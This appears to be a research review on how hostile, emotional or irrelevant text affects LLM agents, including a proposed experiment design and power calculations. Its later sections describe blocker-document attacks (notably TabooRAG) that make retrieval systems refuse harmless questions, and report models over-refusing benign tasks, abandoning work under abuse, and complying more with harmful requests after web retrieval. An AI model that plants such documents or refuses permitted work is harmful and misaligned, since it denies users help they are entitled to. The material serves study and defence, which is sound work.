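Tone might also affect whether a system retrieves a text. After Reichman and colleagues added about a million sarcastic passages to the collection, these made up 4.5% of it but between 9.7% and 16.2% of the top-ranked results, depending on the retriever. The researchers had made these passages by rewriting ones that already ranked highly for the test questions, so their relevance could explain the higher share even if retrievers don't prefer sarcasm. Adding neutral rewrites of the same passages would have shown how much of the effect came from the sarcasm.

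### Irrelevant text is the baseline to beat

An insult is irrelevant to an agent that only has to enter a delivery date, and irrelevant text can cause errors whatever its tone.

The harm irrelevant text does depends on its subject. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how strongly an irrelevant passage pulls a given model toward a wrong answer on a given question. Earlier work reviewed in the paper had found that passages that seemed related to the question made answers worse, while random passages did not. Better search engines can make the problem worse, because the irrelevant passages they return look more relevant. Training can reduce it. Amiraz and colleagues trained models on carefully chosen distracting passages, and these models were up to 7.5% more accurate than models trained on standard data.

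For the supplier's email, the harmless comparison text therefore has to be as closely related to the order as the insults are. If the abusive version mentions late deliveries and incompetent buyers while the comparison text is about the weather, the abusive version could do more damage just because it is on topic.

Agents that use tools can be more sensitive to clutter than models answering factual questions. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered what tools returned while keeping each task solvable. One alteration added useless data, such as time zones and log numbers in a flight booking. On retail customer-service tasks, this lowered the success rate of all 16 model configurations by 5.3 to 8.1 points. On food-delivery tasks, the drop was only 1.0 to 2.4 points.

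Changes to the facts did much more damage than redundant text. GPT-5.2 completed 73.2% of the retail tasks with clean tool results, 66.7% with redundant ones, 54.5% when the results contained misleading remarks, and 49.9% when they contained wrong facts. None of the alterations involved hostile or emotional language. Wang and colleagues tuned them to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference model, so ordinary clutter would probably do less harm. Even so, if insults in a tool result lowered an agent's success by seven points on tasks like these, the extra text alone might explain the whole drop.

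Newer models still have this problem. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on two sets of long tasks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers work across ordinary software applications. They removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors, and compared each altered task with its clean version. Averaged over all the alterations, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on APEX-Agents fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest clean score, fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

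In the five models for which Xu and colleagues could compare types of alteration, irrelevant information did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information was worse on Toolathlon. The irrelevant material could include at least 300 words of backstory added to a user's request. The researchers altered requests, procedures, earlier conversation and tool descriptions but not tool results, so their figures don't give a direct baseline for a hostile email. The figures do suggest that the baseline varies greatly between models and that each model needs its own control.

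Success rates also don't measure the extra tokens an agent may use on tasks it completes. One model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average in the altered tasks it completed, although the median hardly changed, because a few runs had become extremely long. If insults occasionally sent an agent into a loop, a researcher who looked only at typical runs would miss it.

### The missing experiment

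A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that adds insults to an agent's tool results while keeping the facts the same. The study of shopping agents and traumatic stories comes close, but the agents did not receive the stories in tool results.

The experiment would not be difficult to build. Researchers could start with tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as changing an order or booking a flight. Each task would need a tool that returns free text, such as an email or a customer's note, so that the researchers could add a passage to it.

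| Version | Passage added to the tool result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Measures normal performance |
| Filler | Harmless remarks on the same subject | Measures the cost of extra text |
| Insult | Abuse with no request, threat or new fact | Measures the cost of hostility |
| Praise | Equally intense friendly remarks | Checks whether any strong emotion has the same effect |
| False claim | A polite but false statement about the task | Checks that the test can detect a harmful passage |

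The main result would be the difference in task success between the insult and filler versions. If insults and praise lowered success equally, the cause would be emotional language in general. If even the false claim made no difference, the tasks would be too easy or the agents would be ignoring the free text, so a null result for insults would be weak evidence that insults do no harm.

All the added passages should have the same length and position. The researchers would need many insults, each with its own matched filler, because a single insult might work for some accidental reason. They should choose these before the experiment and report the average across all of them, which would avoid EmotionPrompt's mistake. People who don't know the study's purpose could check that no insult contains a command or changes a fact.

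The timing of the hostile text also matters. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents handle broken tools, introduces each fault once, at a controlled step, and leaves the rest of the environment consistent. A test could introduce an insult the same way, ideally in the middle of a task, where Wang and colleagues found that most models were most sensitive to noise. Researchers could then count errors in later steps to see whether the effect lasts. They should also record refusals, extra tool calls, total tokens and omissions from the final summary.

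#### How many runs it would take

Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks with filler and the researchers want to detect a fall to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. If they use different tasks for the two versions, they need

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,100.

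Running both versions of every task is usually more efficient, because difficult tasks then count equally against both. Detecting a fall of Δ in the success rate takes roughly 7.85 × d / Δ² pairs, where d is the share of pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails.

| Share of pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed to detect a five-point fall |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 470 |
| 25% | about 780 |
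| 35% | about 1,100 |

Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical input, so some pairs will differ for reasons unrelated to tone. The researchers could estimate how many by running the filler version twice. In the last row, the two runs agree no more often than they would by chance at these success rates, so pairing has no advantage.

Repeating the same few tasks helps less than adding new ones, because an insult may matter on some tasks and not on others. If each task supplies ten pairs, and the differences within a task have a correlation of 0.05, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. That raises it from 780 to about 1,130, or ten pairs on each of 113 tasks. With all five versions and the repeated filler, each model needs about 6,800 runs. Xu and colleagues ran each kind of alteration once on 25 tasks per benchmark. That can reveal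 large effects, especially when averaged over several models, but on a pass-or-fail benchmark one changed outcome moves a model's score by four percentage points.

An experiment with 780 independent pairs, a quarter of them with different outcomes, would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. An estimated difference of zero would therefore make a five-point fall unlikely, but it would not rule out an effect as small as the half-point gap between angry and happy sentences on maths problems. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a half-point fall instead of a five-point one would take 100 times as many pairs, or about 78,000.

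## Tests in which an agent meets emotional text and then acts

Tone has little effect on a model's answer to a maths problem, but it might affect what an agent does, because an agent makes many choices, some with no right answer. Two groups tested this in 2026 and got different results. In one experiment, shopping agents that had read a traumatic story bought less healthy food. In the other, an infuriating scene barely changed how well agents played a gambling game. Other researchers have exposed agents to rude opponents and angry users, which comes closer to hostility. None of these experiments puts hostile text in retrieved content while the agent is working on an unrelated task.

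### Shopping after a traumatic story

The shopping experiment grew out of work with questionnaires. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported, and mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its starting level. The questionnaire recorded only text answers. Ziv Ben-Zion, who worked on that study, and three colleagues then tested whether such stories also change what an agent does. They published the results in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026 as *Inducing state anxiety in LLM agents reproduces human-like biases in consumer decision-making*.

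SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026), a blog essay, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each filled a grocery basket from a simulated Walmart catalogue on a budget of $27, $54 or $108. Before shopping, the agent read one of five stories, about a car accident, an armed ambush, a natural disaster, a physical attack or military combat. The researchers ran every combination of model, budget and story 50 times, for 2,250 runs. In another 450 runs, the agents instead read neutral passages, such as an account of how a two-chamber legislature works or a description of a calm morning walk.

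The researchers then scored each basket's healthiness from 0 to 1, using a measure adapted from British and European nutrition ratings that the agents did not know about. After the traumatic stories, the score fell for all three models, by an average of 0.105. The drop ranged from 0.081 for the physical attack to 0.126 for the ambush. The neutral passages changed the score by about 0.007.

The neutral passages make it unlikely that the effect came simply from adding text. However, they differ from the traumatic stories in subject as well as emotion. An agent might take a story about a car accident as information about the person it is shopping for, and someone who has just survived an accident might want comfort food or meals that need no cooking. In that case, the agent would be responding to the story's claims rather than its tone. Testing a flat, factual report of the same accident would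 help distinguish between these explanations.

The agents also did what they were asked to do, since nobody had asked for healthy food. The score measures a preference in a choice that the task didn't specify. An agent with the same tendency could still enter every supplier's delivery date correctly.

### Why the effect looks so large

SmarterArticles gives effect sizes between 1.07 and 2.05 and sets them against experimental psychology, where 0.8 counts as large. These figures are values of Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results:

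d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in the two conditions, and s is the standard deviation within a condition. A large d can therefore come from a big difference between the averages or a small spread. Dividing the average drop of 0.105 by the reported effect sizes suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 between runs.

That spread is not comparable with the spread in a human experiment. Fifty runs of one model, with the same budget and story, resemble one shopper repeating the same trip 50 times. A human experiment usually compares people with different tastes and diets. Suppose each person's baskets vary by 0.05 from trip to trip, while people's usual baskets differ from one another by 0.20. The total spread is then √(0.05² + 0.20²), or about 0.21. The table shows how d changes if the drop stays the same. The spreads in the last two rows are invented.

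| Who is shopping | Drop in health score | Standard deviation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated | 0.105 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| The same model with less random output | 0.105 | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| Many different people | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

The quality of the groceries falls by the same amount in every row, but a researcher could more than double the effect size just by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

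Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants have run into this problem. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 gave the same response every time, so effect sizes could not be calculated. It identifies temperature as one cause of the reduced variation. A revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants in five experiments. Most of the simulations got the direction of the effects right. However, their median effect sizes were 4.9 to 8.2 times those of the real participants, depending on how much the model knew about each person, partly because the simulated responses varied less. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models sometimes produce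 significant results where the human study found none.

The raw scores are a better guide to the grocery result. They fell by 0.105, which is about a tenth of the scale and 15 times the change after neutral passages. The effect on these three models is clear, but it doesn't show that stories affect the models more than they affect people.

### A gambling game after an infuriating scene

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 and repeatedly draws from four decks. Every draw earns money, but some also carry a penalty, so the player does well by learning from experience which decks pay off. The last column shows the payoffs in the standard version.

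| Deck | Gain per draw | Penalties | Result of ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but very large | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent but small | Gain $250 |
| D | $50 | Rare and moderate | Gain $250 |

The net score is the number of draws from the good decks, C and D, minus the number from the bad decks, A and B. If an agent's 20 draws are three from A, four from B, five from C and eight from D, its net score is 13 − 7 = 6. Switching one draw from a bad deck to a good one would raise the score by two.

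Psychologists had found that mood affects how quickly people learn this game. Ho and colleagues also built on a 2023 experiment in which prompts designed to induce anxiety made GPT-3.5 explore more in a simpler gambling task and give more biased answers. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would produce a given emotion and describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. Before the game began, they inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own answer to a question about how it was feeling. In one angry scene, the model witnesses unfairness but is not insulted itself. A friend loses a job to someone who never contributed anything, while the rest of the team watches in silence.

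Ho and colleagues tested happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety, and concentrated on anger because it produced strong and consistent scenes. Three people who read a sample of 80 scenes identified the intended emotion 95% of the time on average. The main experiment used four small open models, GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, each in three agent designs:

- The Query agent receives a list of its past choices and their results before each draw.
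- The ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning before it chooses.
- The Reflexion agent keeps brief notes on strategy and revises them as it plays.

Each model played 18 games with anger and 18 without under each design. Each pair of games used the same random seed and so had the same payoffs. The researchers also varied which letters stood for the good decks, because the models tended to favour certain letters on the first draw. The table shows how anger changed the average net score over the first 40 draws.

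| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.00 | +1.67 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.33 | −4.00 | −4.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −7.56 | +0.11 | −1.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.78 | −3.44 | −0.44 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues ran 48 tests of anger, covering the net score for draws 1–20, draws 21–40 and all 40 draws, as well as the final profit. Two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The researchers concluded that induced emotion had no reliable average effect.

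The results don't rule out a small effect, however. Nine of the 12 differences in the table are negative, and the average is −2.1, or about one good draw in 40 becoming a bad one. Profit fell in 10 of the 12 combinations, including all nine that used the three smaller models. This is weak evidence of harm, since the games share seeds and the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. But many of the individual tests could not have detected an effect that small. For the Reflexion agents, anger had to change at least three or four draws out of 20 for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

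#### When anger did make a difference

Ho and colleagues then looked for narrower effects. When the Reflexion agent built on GPT-oss-20b had drawn mostly from the bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it tended to stay with them if it had an angry scene in its context, and was more likely to switch if it didn't. Qwen3 showed a weak version of the same pattern.

Anger also changed how soon some agents settled on one deck, which the researchers measured by the first time an agent drew from the same deck three times in a row. With anger, the Query agent built on Qwen2.5 reached that point about 11 rounds earlier, while the one built on GPT-oss-20b reached it later. Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices in the next 20 rounds.

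If the first pattern is real, it would matter for an agent that learns as it works. For example, an agent choosing among suppliers might keep ordering from one that delivers late. But the researchers looked at these patterns only after finding no general effect, and they examined several measures across many combinations of model and design, so some striking results are likely by chance even if anger has no effect.

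### Why the two results may differ

Sample size is unlikely to be the main reason. Eighteen matched pairs of games give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and even the smallest effect on groceries was larger than that. If anger had disrupted the gambling agents as strongly, relative to their ordinary variation, a difference should have appeared in most of the 12 combinations.

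The shopping agents ran on much larger models, which may draw more inferences from a story, such as what a frightened person would want to eat. But in the gambling study, GPT-oss-20b was the largest of the four models and its average score was the least affected. Size alone could explain both studies only if the effect shrank as models grew and then returned in the largest ones.

The texts also differ. Ben-Zion and colleagues used the same five stories throughout, so any peculiarity of a story affected every run that used it. In the gambling game, each model wrote a new scene for each run. Varying the scenes makes the game a better test of anger in general, but it also makes the results noisier. The traumatic stories describe physical danger, while the sample angry scene is about an injustice at work. A model might also treat a scene it wrote differently from a story it receives.

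The difference between the tasks may matter most. A shopping agent can choose crisps or lentils and get no feedback that either choice was a mistake, while a gambling agent sees its gains and losses after every draw and so has reason to correct itself each time. Cherep and colleagues' shopping agents were likewise easiest to sway when the products were evenly matched.

A researcher could test this explanation by asking the shopping agents for healthy food and showing them the health score after each trip. If the traumatic stories still made the baskets less healthy, the lack of feedback would not explain the effect.

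### Debating a rude opponent

Simulated debates come closer to testing hostility because one agent insults another. In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) assigned two agents built on Llama 3.1 405B to opposite sides of a controversial topic. In some debates, Mangold instructed one agent to be rude. The mild version was sarcastic and smug, the moderate version belittled its opponent's intelligence, and the heavy version used open insults. A debate ended when one agent said it was convinced or when a moderator agent judged that the two agreed.

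Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) added two models in *Beyond Inefficiency* and ran about 1,000 debates per model at each level of rudeness. The table gives the average number of arguments before a debate ended and the share of debates the rude side won.

| Model | Both polite | Mild | Moderate | Heavy | Rude side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 | Too few debates | 60–61% |
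| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.7 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 61–64% |
| Mistral 24B | 8.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 74–75% |

Llama has no result for heavy rudeness because it refused to produce enough of those debates. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may resist rudeness better, but the three models come from three developers and differ in much more than size.

The larger problem is that the instructions affect the rude agent as well as its opponent. An agent told to dismiss its opponent's arguments as idiotic will probably concede less often. That would make debates longer and help the rude side win even if the insults had no effect on the polite agent.

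Stubbornness could explain almost all of Llama's result. Suppose a polite agent has the same small chance of conceding on every turn, and a rude agent concedes at k times that rate. Debates with one rude agent then last about 2/(1 + k) times as long as polite ones, and the rude side wins 1/(1 + k) of them. If k is 0.6, debates are 25% longer and the rude side wins 62.5%. Llama's debates were 22% to 25% longer, and its rude side won 60% to 61%.

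Stubbornness explains less of the increase for the other models. Given how often the rude side won, stubbornness alone would lengthen debates by about 25% for GPT-OSS and 50% for Mistral. The actual increases were 42% to 74% for GPT-OSS and 58% to 143% for Mistral. Rudeness may have caused some of the remaining increase by affecting the polite agent. Mangold noticed that polite agents spent turns restating their arguments, calming their opponents and clearing up misunderstandings. An abusive email might cause similar wasted work, but these agents had to answer the opponent insulting them, and their task was the argument itself.

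### Working for an angry user

Several benchmarks test how tool-using agents serve a difficult customer played by another language model. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ and 157 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Its impatient customer becomes angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and responds with abuse, threats or demands to hurry. After the first outburst, the customer remains cynical for the rest of the conversation. A task counts as a success only if the final database exactly matches the correct one. The researchers reran any conversation in which the customer had not given the agent all the necessary information.

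They also tested a chatty customer, who raises unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a cooperative customer.

| Model | Impatient, MultiWOZ | Chatty, MultiWOZ | Impatient, τ-bench | Chatty, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −2.0 | −3.4 | −0.4 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | +3.1 | −13.8 | −3.2 | −5.2 |
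| Qwen3-235B | −8.4 | −20.5 | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −7.3 | −21.1 | −3.1 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −15.1 | −13.2 | −4.0 | −7.1 |

Impatient customers lowered the agents' success by 4.4 points on average, and chatty customers by 10.7. The chatty customer lowered success more in nine of the ten comparisons, so anger is not an especially effective way to derail these agents, and friendly digressions can be worse.

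Shim and colleagues attribute the effect of anger partly to apologies. Every model apologized far more often to impatient customers. Apologies could make the customer angrier, and because each task allowed only 30 steps, they also used up steps the agent needed for the booking. The models that apologized most also tended to have the largest drops in performance. On τ-bench, difficult customers also made agents hand tasks over to a human too often. The researchers excluded the eight tasks where a handover was the correct solution, because agents could have passed them for the wrong reason.

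These results do not isolate the effect of insults, because customers also reveal what they want when they make threats or demand that the agent hurry. Customers get angry only after something has gone wrong or taken too long, so a capable agent may look resistant to anger partly because it gives them fewer reasons to become angry. Training on conversations with difficult customers can help. A small Qwen model completed 85.1% of tasks for impatient customers when trained only on conversations with cooperative ones, and 89.6% when its training also included difficult customers.

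*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses on an extended version of τ-bench, in which a model played impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent users. Each trait was produced by altering that model's internal activity, which kept the behaviour more consistent over a long conversation than written instructions did. The agents' success fell by an average of 4% to 20%, and by as much as 46% for one agent model. The figures cover all four kinds of user, and an incoherent user makes the request itself harder to understand, which an insult need not do.

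Simulated anger may also differ from real anger. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user, twice the average effect of impatience in Shim and colleagues' tests. An agent can also finish its task and still respond badly to anger. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of simulated complaints, warns that agents may abandon an appropriate way of handling a problem under pressure from a customer.

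#### Repeated abuse

Newer models respond very differently from one another when the abuse continues. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without tools on harmless coding, factual, planning and writing tasks. Over five messages, the user went from a neutral request to frustration, then an insult, then sustained personal abuse. Each model had 48 such conversations in English and Chinese. The table describes the replies to the fifth message. "Ended the conversation" means that the model said flatly that it would not continue and offered no way to resume.

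| Model | Ended the conversation | Did some work on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 92% |

Both Claude models always said they remained available but seldom did any work in the same reply. A test that counted only outright refusals would have rated them as highly as Grok 4.5, which nearly always kept working.

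No model ended a conversation during the first three messages, which included the first insult. Models ended 4 of the 384 conversations at the fourth message and 62 at the fifth. Tests that add a single angry sentence, such as those in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, could therefore miss a response that appears only after repeated abuse. Guey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the accumulated history or the harsher wording of the last message. They also tried two of the tasks with a user who was frustrated but never insulting. On those tasks, models ended 1 of 64 conversations with the frustrated user and 11 of 96 with the abusive one.

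The figures for work are less certain because the three other models that rated the replies saw only the last message and the answer to it. They could not check whether the work was correct or belonged to the original task.

### From an angry user to an angry stranger

A user who insults an agent also reads its replies, so apologizing or ending the conversation at least addresses the person responsible. If the agent stopped work because a supplier insulted it in an email, it would abandon the buyer who gave it the task and had done nothing wrong. Developers also train models to give a user's words more weight than retrieved text. Both differences suggest that the same insult should have less effect in an email than in a user's message, although role labels don't reliably predict how a model treats text.

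Some possible mechanisms don't depend on who is speaking. In the shopping experiment, the traumatic stories were not directed at the agent and it didn't have to reply to them, but they were in its context when it made its choices, as an abusive email would be. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the speaker altogether by directly changing emotion-related activity inside the model, so their work doesn't show whether a hostile email would produce the same change.

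With a modest change, Shim and colleagues' benchmark could test abuse from someone other than the customer. The simulated customer would stay polite while the same abuse appeared in a note attached to the booking, and a friendly note of equal length would serve as the control. If anger hurts the agent's performance mainly by drawing apologies, most of the loss should disappear, because the agent would have nobody to apologize to.

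## Tests in which retrieved text makes a model refuse

An agent that reads abuse in a document may stop work. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and threatening or hateful text can make a harmless task look dangerous. Retrieved text can cause such refusals, and in some tests it did so more than half the time. In nearly all of these tests, however, the text discussed a dangerous subject in a calm tone.

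### Why a harmless task can look dangerous

Safety training uses many examples of harmful requests to teach a model to refuse them. These requests also contain harmless details, and the model can learn to refuse in response to the details alone. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls these details refusal triggers. For instance, a model trained to refuse questions about poisoning someone's tea might also refuse questions about what is safe to put in tea.

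The text a model works on can trigger a refusal, just as the request can. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Labelling that sentence harms nobody, so a refusal is an error. To avoid it, the model has to distinguish the dangerous words in the sentence from the user's request.

The effect of a small addition depends on how close the model already is to refusing the task. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) describes a test of four small models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusals increased when the researchers added a short claim that the user had legal authority, though such a claim might have been expected to reduce them. The researchers suggest that the prompts were already near the boundary for refusal and the addition pushed them over it. A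 request to enter a delivery date is presumably much further from that boundary.

### RAGREFUSE

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGREFUSE, a benchmark that measures refusals caused by retrieved text. Each of its 2,970 items combines a question with three, five or seven passages. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a mixed category, and about half are benign. Some passages give safe instructions in the same field as the question, and others describe something harmful. In one item, a question about evaluating chest pain comes with two passages on standard medical checks and a third about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

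The passages appeared in 15 arrangements, such as three benign ones (BBB), two benign and one harmful (BBH), or seven harmful ones. A language model classified each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which declines the question and offers something else. Refusing a benign question in either way counted as over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B over-refused 53.4% of the time and Qwen1.5 7B 4.7%.

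Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. A mixture such as BHB, with one harmful passage between two harmless ones, doubled the refusal rate. Increasing the number of passages from three to seven while keeping the same pattern raised refusals by roughly 20–25%. Llama refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and least often in cybersecurity and the mixed category. Qwen refused rarely, mainly in finance.

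Maskey and colleagues also conclude that the arrangement of the passages matters, but the evidence that order alone has an effect is weak. The test set has 263 benign questions, an average of 17.5 for each arrangement. Two arrangements with the same number of harmful passages, such as HHB and HBH, would have to differ by about 33 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

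Missing information might also explain the effect of density. The models had instructions to answer only from the passages, and a set of only harmful passages may not contain the answer to a benign question. If a model said it could not answer for that reason, the judge might have counted the response as a refusal. The judge's instructions defined a refusal as unwillingness to answer, but they also listed phrases such as "I'm unable to" as typical signs of one. Replacing the harmful passages with irrelevant, harmless ones would have shown how many refusals came from missing information.

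The gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance. Maskey and colleagues attribute it to Qwen reasoning before it answers, but Qwen1.5 is an ordinary chat model, so differences in safety training are a more likely cause. They also call the Llama model version 3 in one place and 3.1 in another, which matters because another study found that refusals dropped suddenly between those two versions.

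### The task matters as well as the text

The other study, *COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025), used real documents. The researchers selected passages that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe from English translations of two religious collections, the Islamic hadith and the Jewish Talmud. They gave these passages to 13 models with eight tasks, including answering questions, summarizing and translating. Scholars do all of these tasks with both collections, so the researchers counted every refusal as an error.

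Refusals depended heavily on the task. With no system prompt, Llama 2 refused 1% of questions, 11% of summaries and 31% of translations. GPT-4o-mini refused 78% of hadith translations when its system prompt stressed ethics. Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training contains many more examples of question answering than of translation, so models learn more clearly when to refuse a question. An agent translating or summarizing a threatening email may therefore be more likely to refuse than one that only has to find a date in it.

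The scoring method makes the reported refusal rates higher than a user would see. The researchers generated five responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any of them was a refusal. Among the models that refused often enough to analyse, the average refusal rate was 12% when the task was to answer questions from one passage. If every prompt had the same risk of refusal, about 2.5% of individual responses would be refusals.

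### Documents built to block an answer

An attacker can plant a "blocker document" to make a system refuse a harmless question, a targeted form of degradation. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such attack, TabooRAG, and compared it with earlier ones. (Li and Wang's group is different from the EmotionPrompt researchers.) The table shows how often each attack stopped GPT-5.2 from answering across three sets of questions, with and without a filter that screened new documents for planted commands.

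| Attack | Content of the planted document | Blocked without filter | Blocked with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming (2024) | Strings of text found by trial and error | 20–25% | 5–7% |
| MutedRAG (2025) | A harmful command meant to provoke a refusal | 2–6% | 0–3% |
| WDoS (2025) | A safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 9–88% | 0–1% |
| TabooRAG (2026) | Claims that make answering look risky | 69–95% | 68–76% |

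Newer models increasingly ignore the odd text and commands that older attacks rely on. TabooRAG instead uses documents that make it seem that an answer would cause physical harm, spread bias or break a rule, so the model's safety training leads it to refuse. Across nine models and three sets of questions, the attack blocked an average of 66.2% of the questions that the models had answered without it, or 62.1% with the filter.

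In TabooRAG, the attacker tests and revises each document on a model they can use freely, then plants it in a system built on another model, which they never query. Documents refined only against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of the questions in one set. Li and colleagues think this works because developers train their models to refuse similar things. To check, they used refusals by other developers' models to predict which questions a given model would refuse. Given one question the model refused and one it didn't, the prediction ranked the refused one higher about 80% of the time.

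For GPT-5.2, the system retrieved the planted document for 71% to 100% of the questions, depending on the set. Dividing the attack's success rates by these retrieval rates suggests that the document blocked an answer more than 90% of the time once GPT-5.2 had read it. No insult or emotional story in the experiments described earlier affected task success nearly as much. However, the attacker had to prepare a separate document for each question.

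The success rates include replies of "I don't know", which might only mean that the model lacked information. Li and colleagues tested 212 such replies by removing the instruction to use that phrase. The model then refused explicitly in 206 cases, so most of these replies appear to be refusals. The questions were not especially sensitive either. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 as far from any risky topic.

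### Dangerous subjects and hostile tone

These studies varied the text's topic or claims, but none compared a hostile version with a calm one. RAGREFUSE's harmful passages are mostly step-by-step instructions. The religious texts mention warfare and punishment but contain no abuse aimed at the reader. TabooRAG's documents are deliberately neutral and official, which suggests that a document doesn't need to sound angry to block an answer, and that anger might make it less credible.

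In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hate speech while preserving its meaning. The models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These figures include replies that completed the task but added moral advice.

An automated classifier generally rated the refused texts as more toxic than average, and the refusal rate also varied with the group targeted. Texts about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the whole dataset. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. Swear words appeared in roughly half of the refused texts in one dataset, 60% in another and 20% in the third. Im and colleagues conclude that swearing matters less than toxic meaning. Establishing that requires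 comparing the share of refused texts that contain swearing with the share of all texts that do.

If they are right, a supplier who swears about a late payment is less likely to cause a refusal than one who attacks the buyer's nationality without swearing. Even hate speech might cause fewer refusals in an agent's inbox than it did here, because these models had to rewrite it, while an agent that only needs the delivery date can ignore it.

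A direct test would vary subject and tone separately. The agent would read a calm email about a plan to hurt someone, a furious one about the same plan, and a calm and a furious complaint about late deliveries. If only the two emails about violence caused refusals, the subject would be the cause. If hostility itself has an effect, the furious complaint should also cause refusals.

### When retrieval makes models less cautious

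Other researchers have found that retrieval makes models refuse less. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five models on harmful requests that they should have refused, giving them no retrieval, access to Wikipedia or web search. Average refusals fell from 97% without retrieval to 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with web search on one set of requests, and from 84% to 63% and 61% on another. Yu and colleagues argue that the presence of retrieved text changes a model's behaviour, largely regardless of what the text contains.

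Later experiments suggest that the content of the retrieved text is responsible instead. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) introduced a test called AgentREVEAL, which combines 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. A judge scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, the average score was 1.80 without retrieval, 2.66 when the agent fetched a page on the subject of the request, and 1.72 when the page was off-topic.

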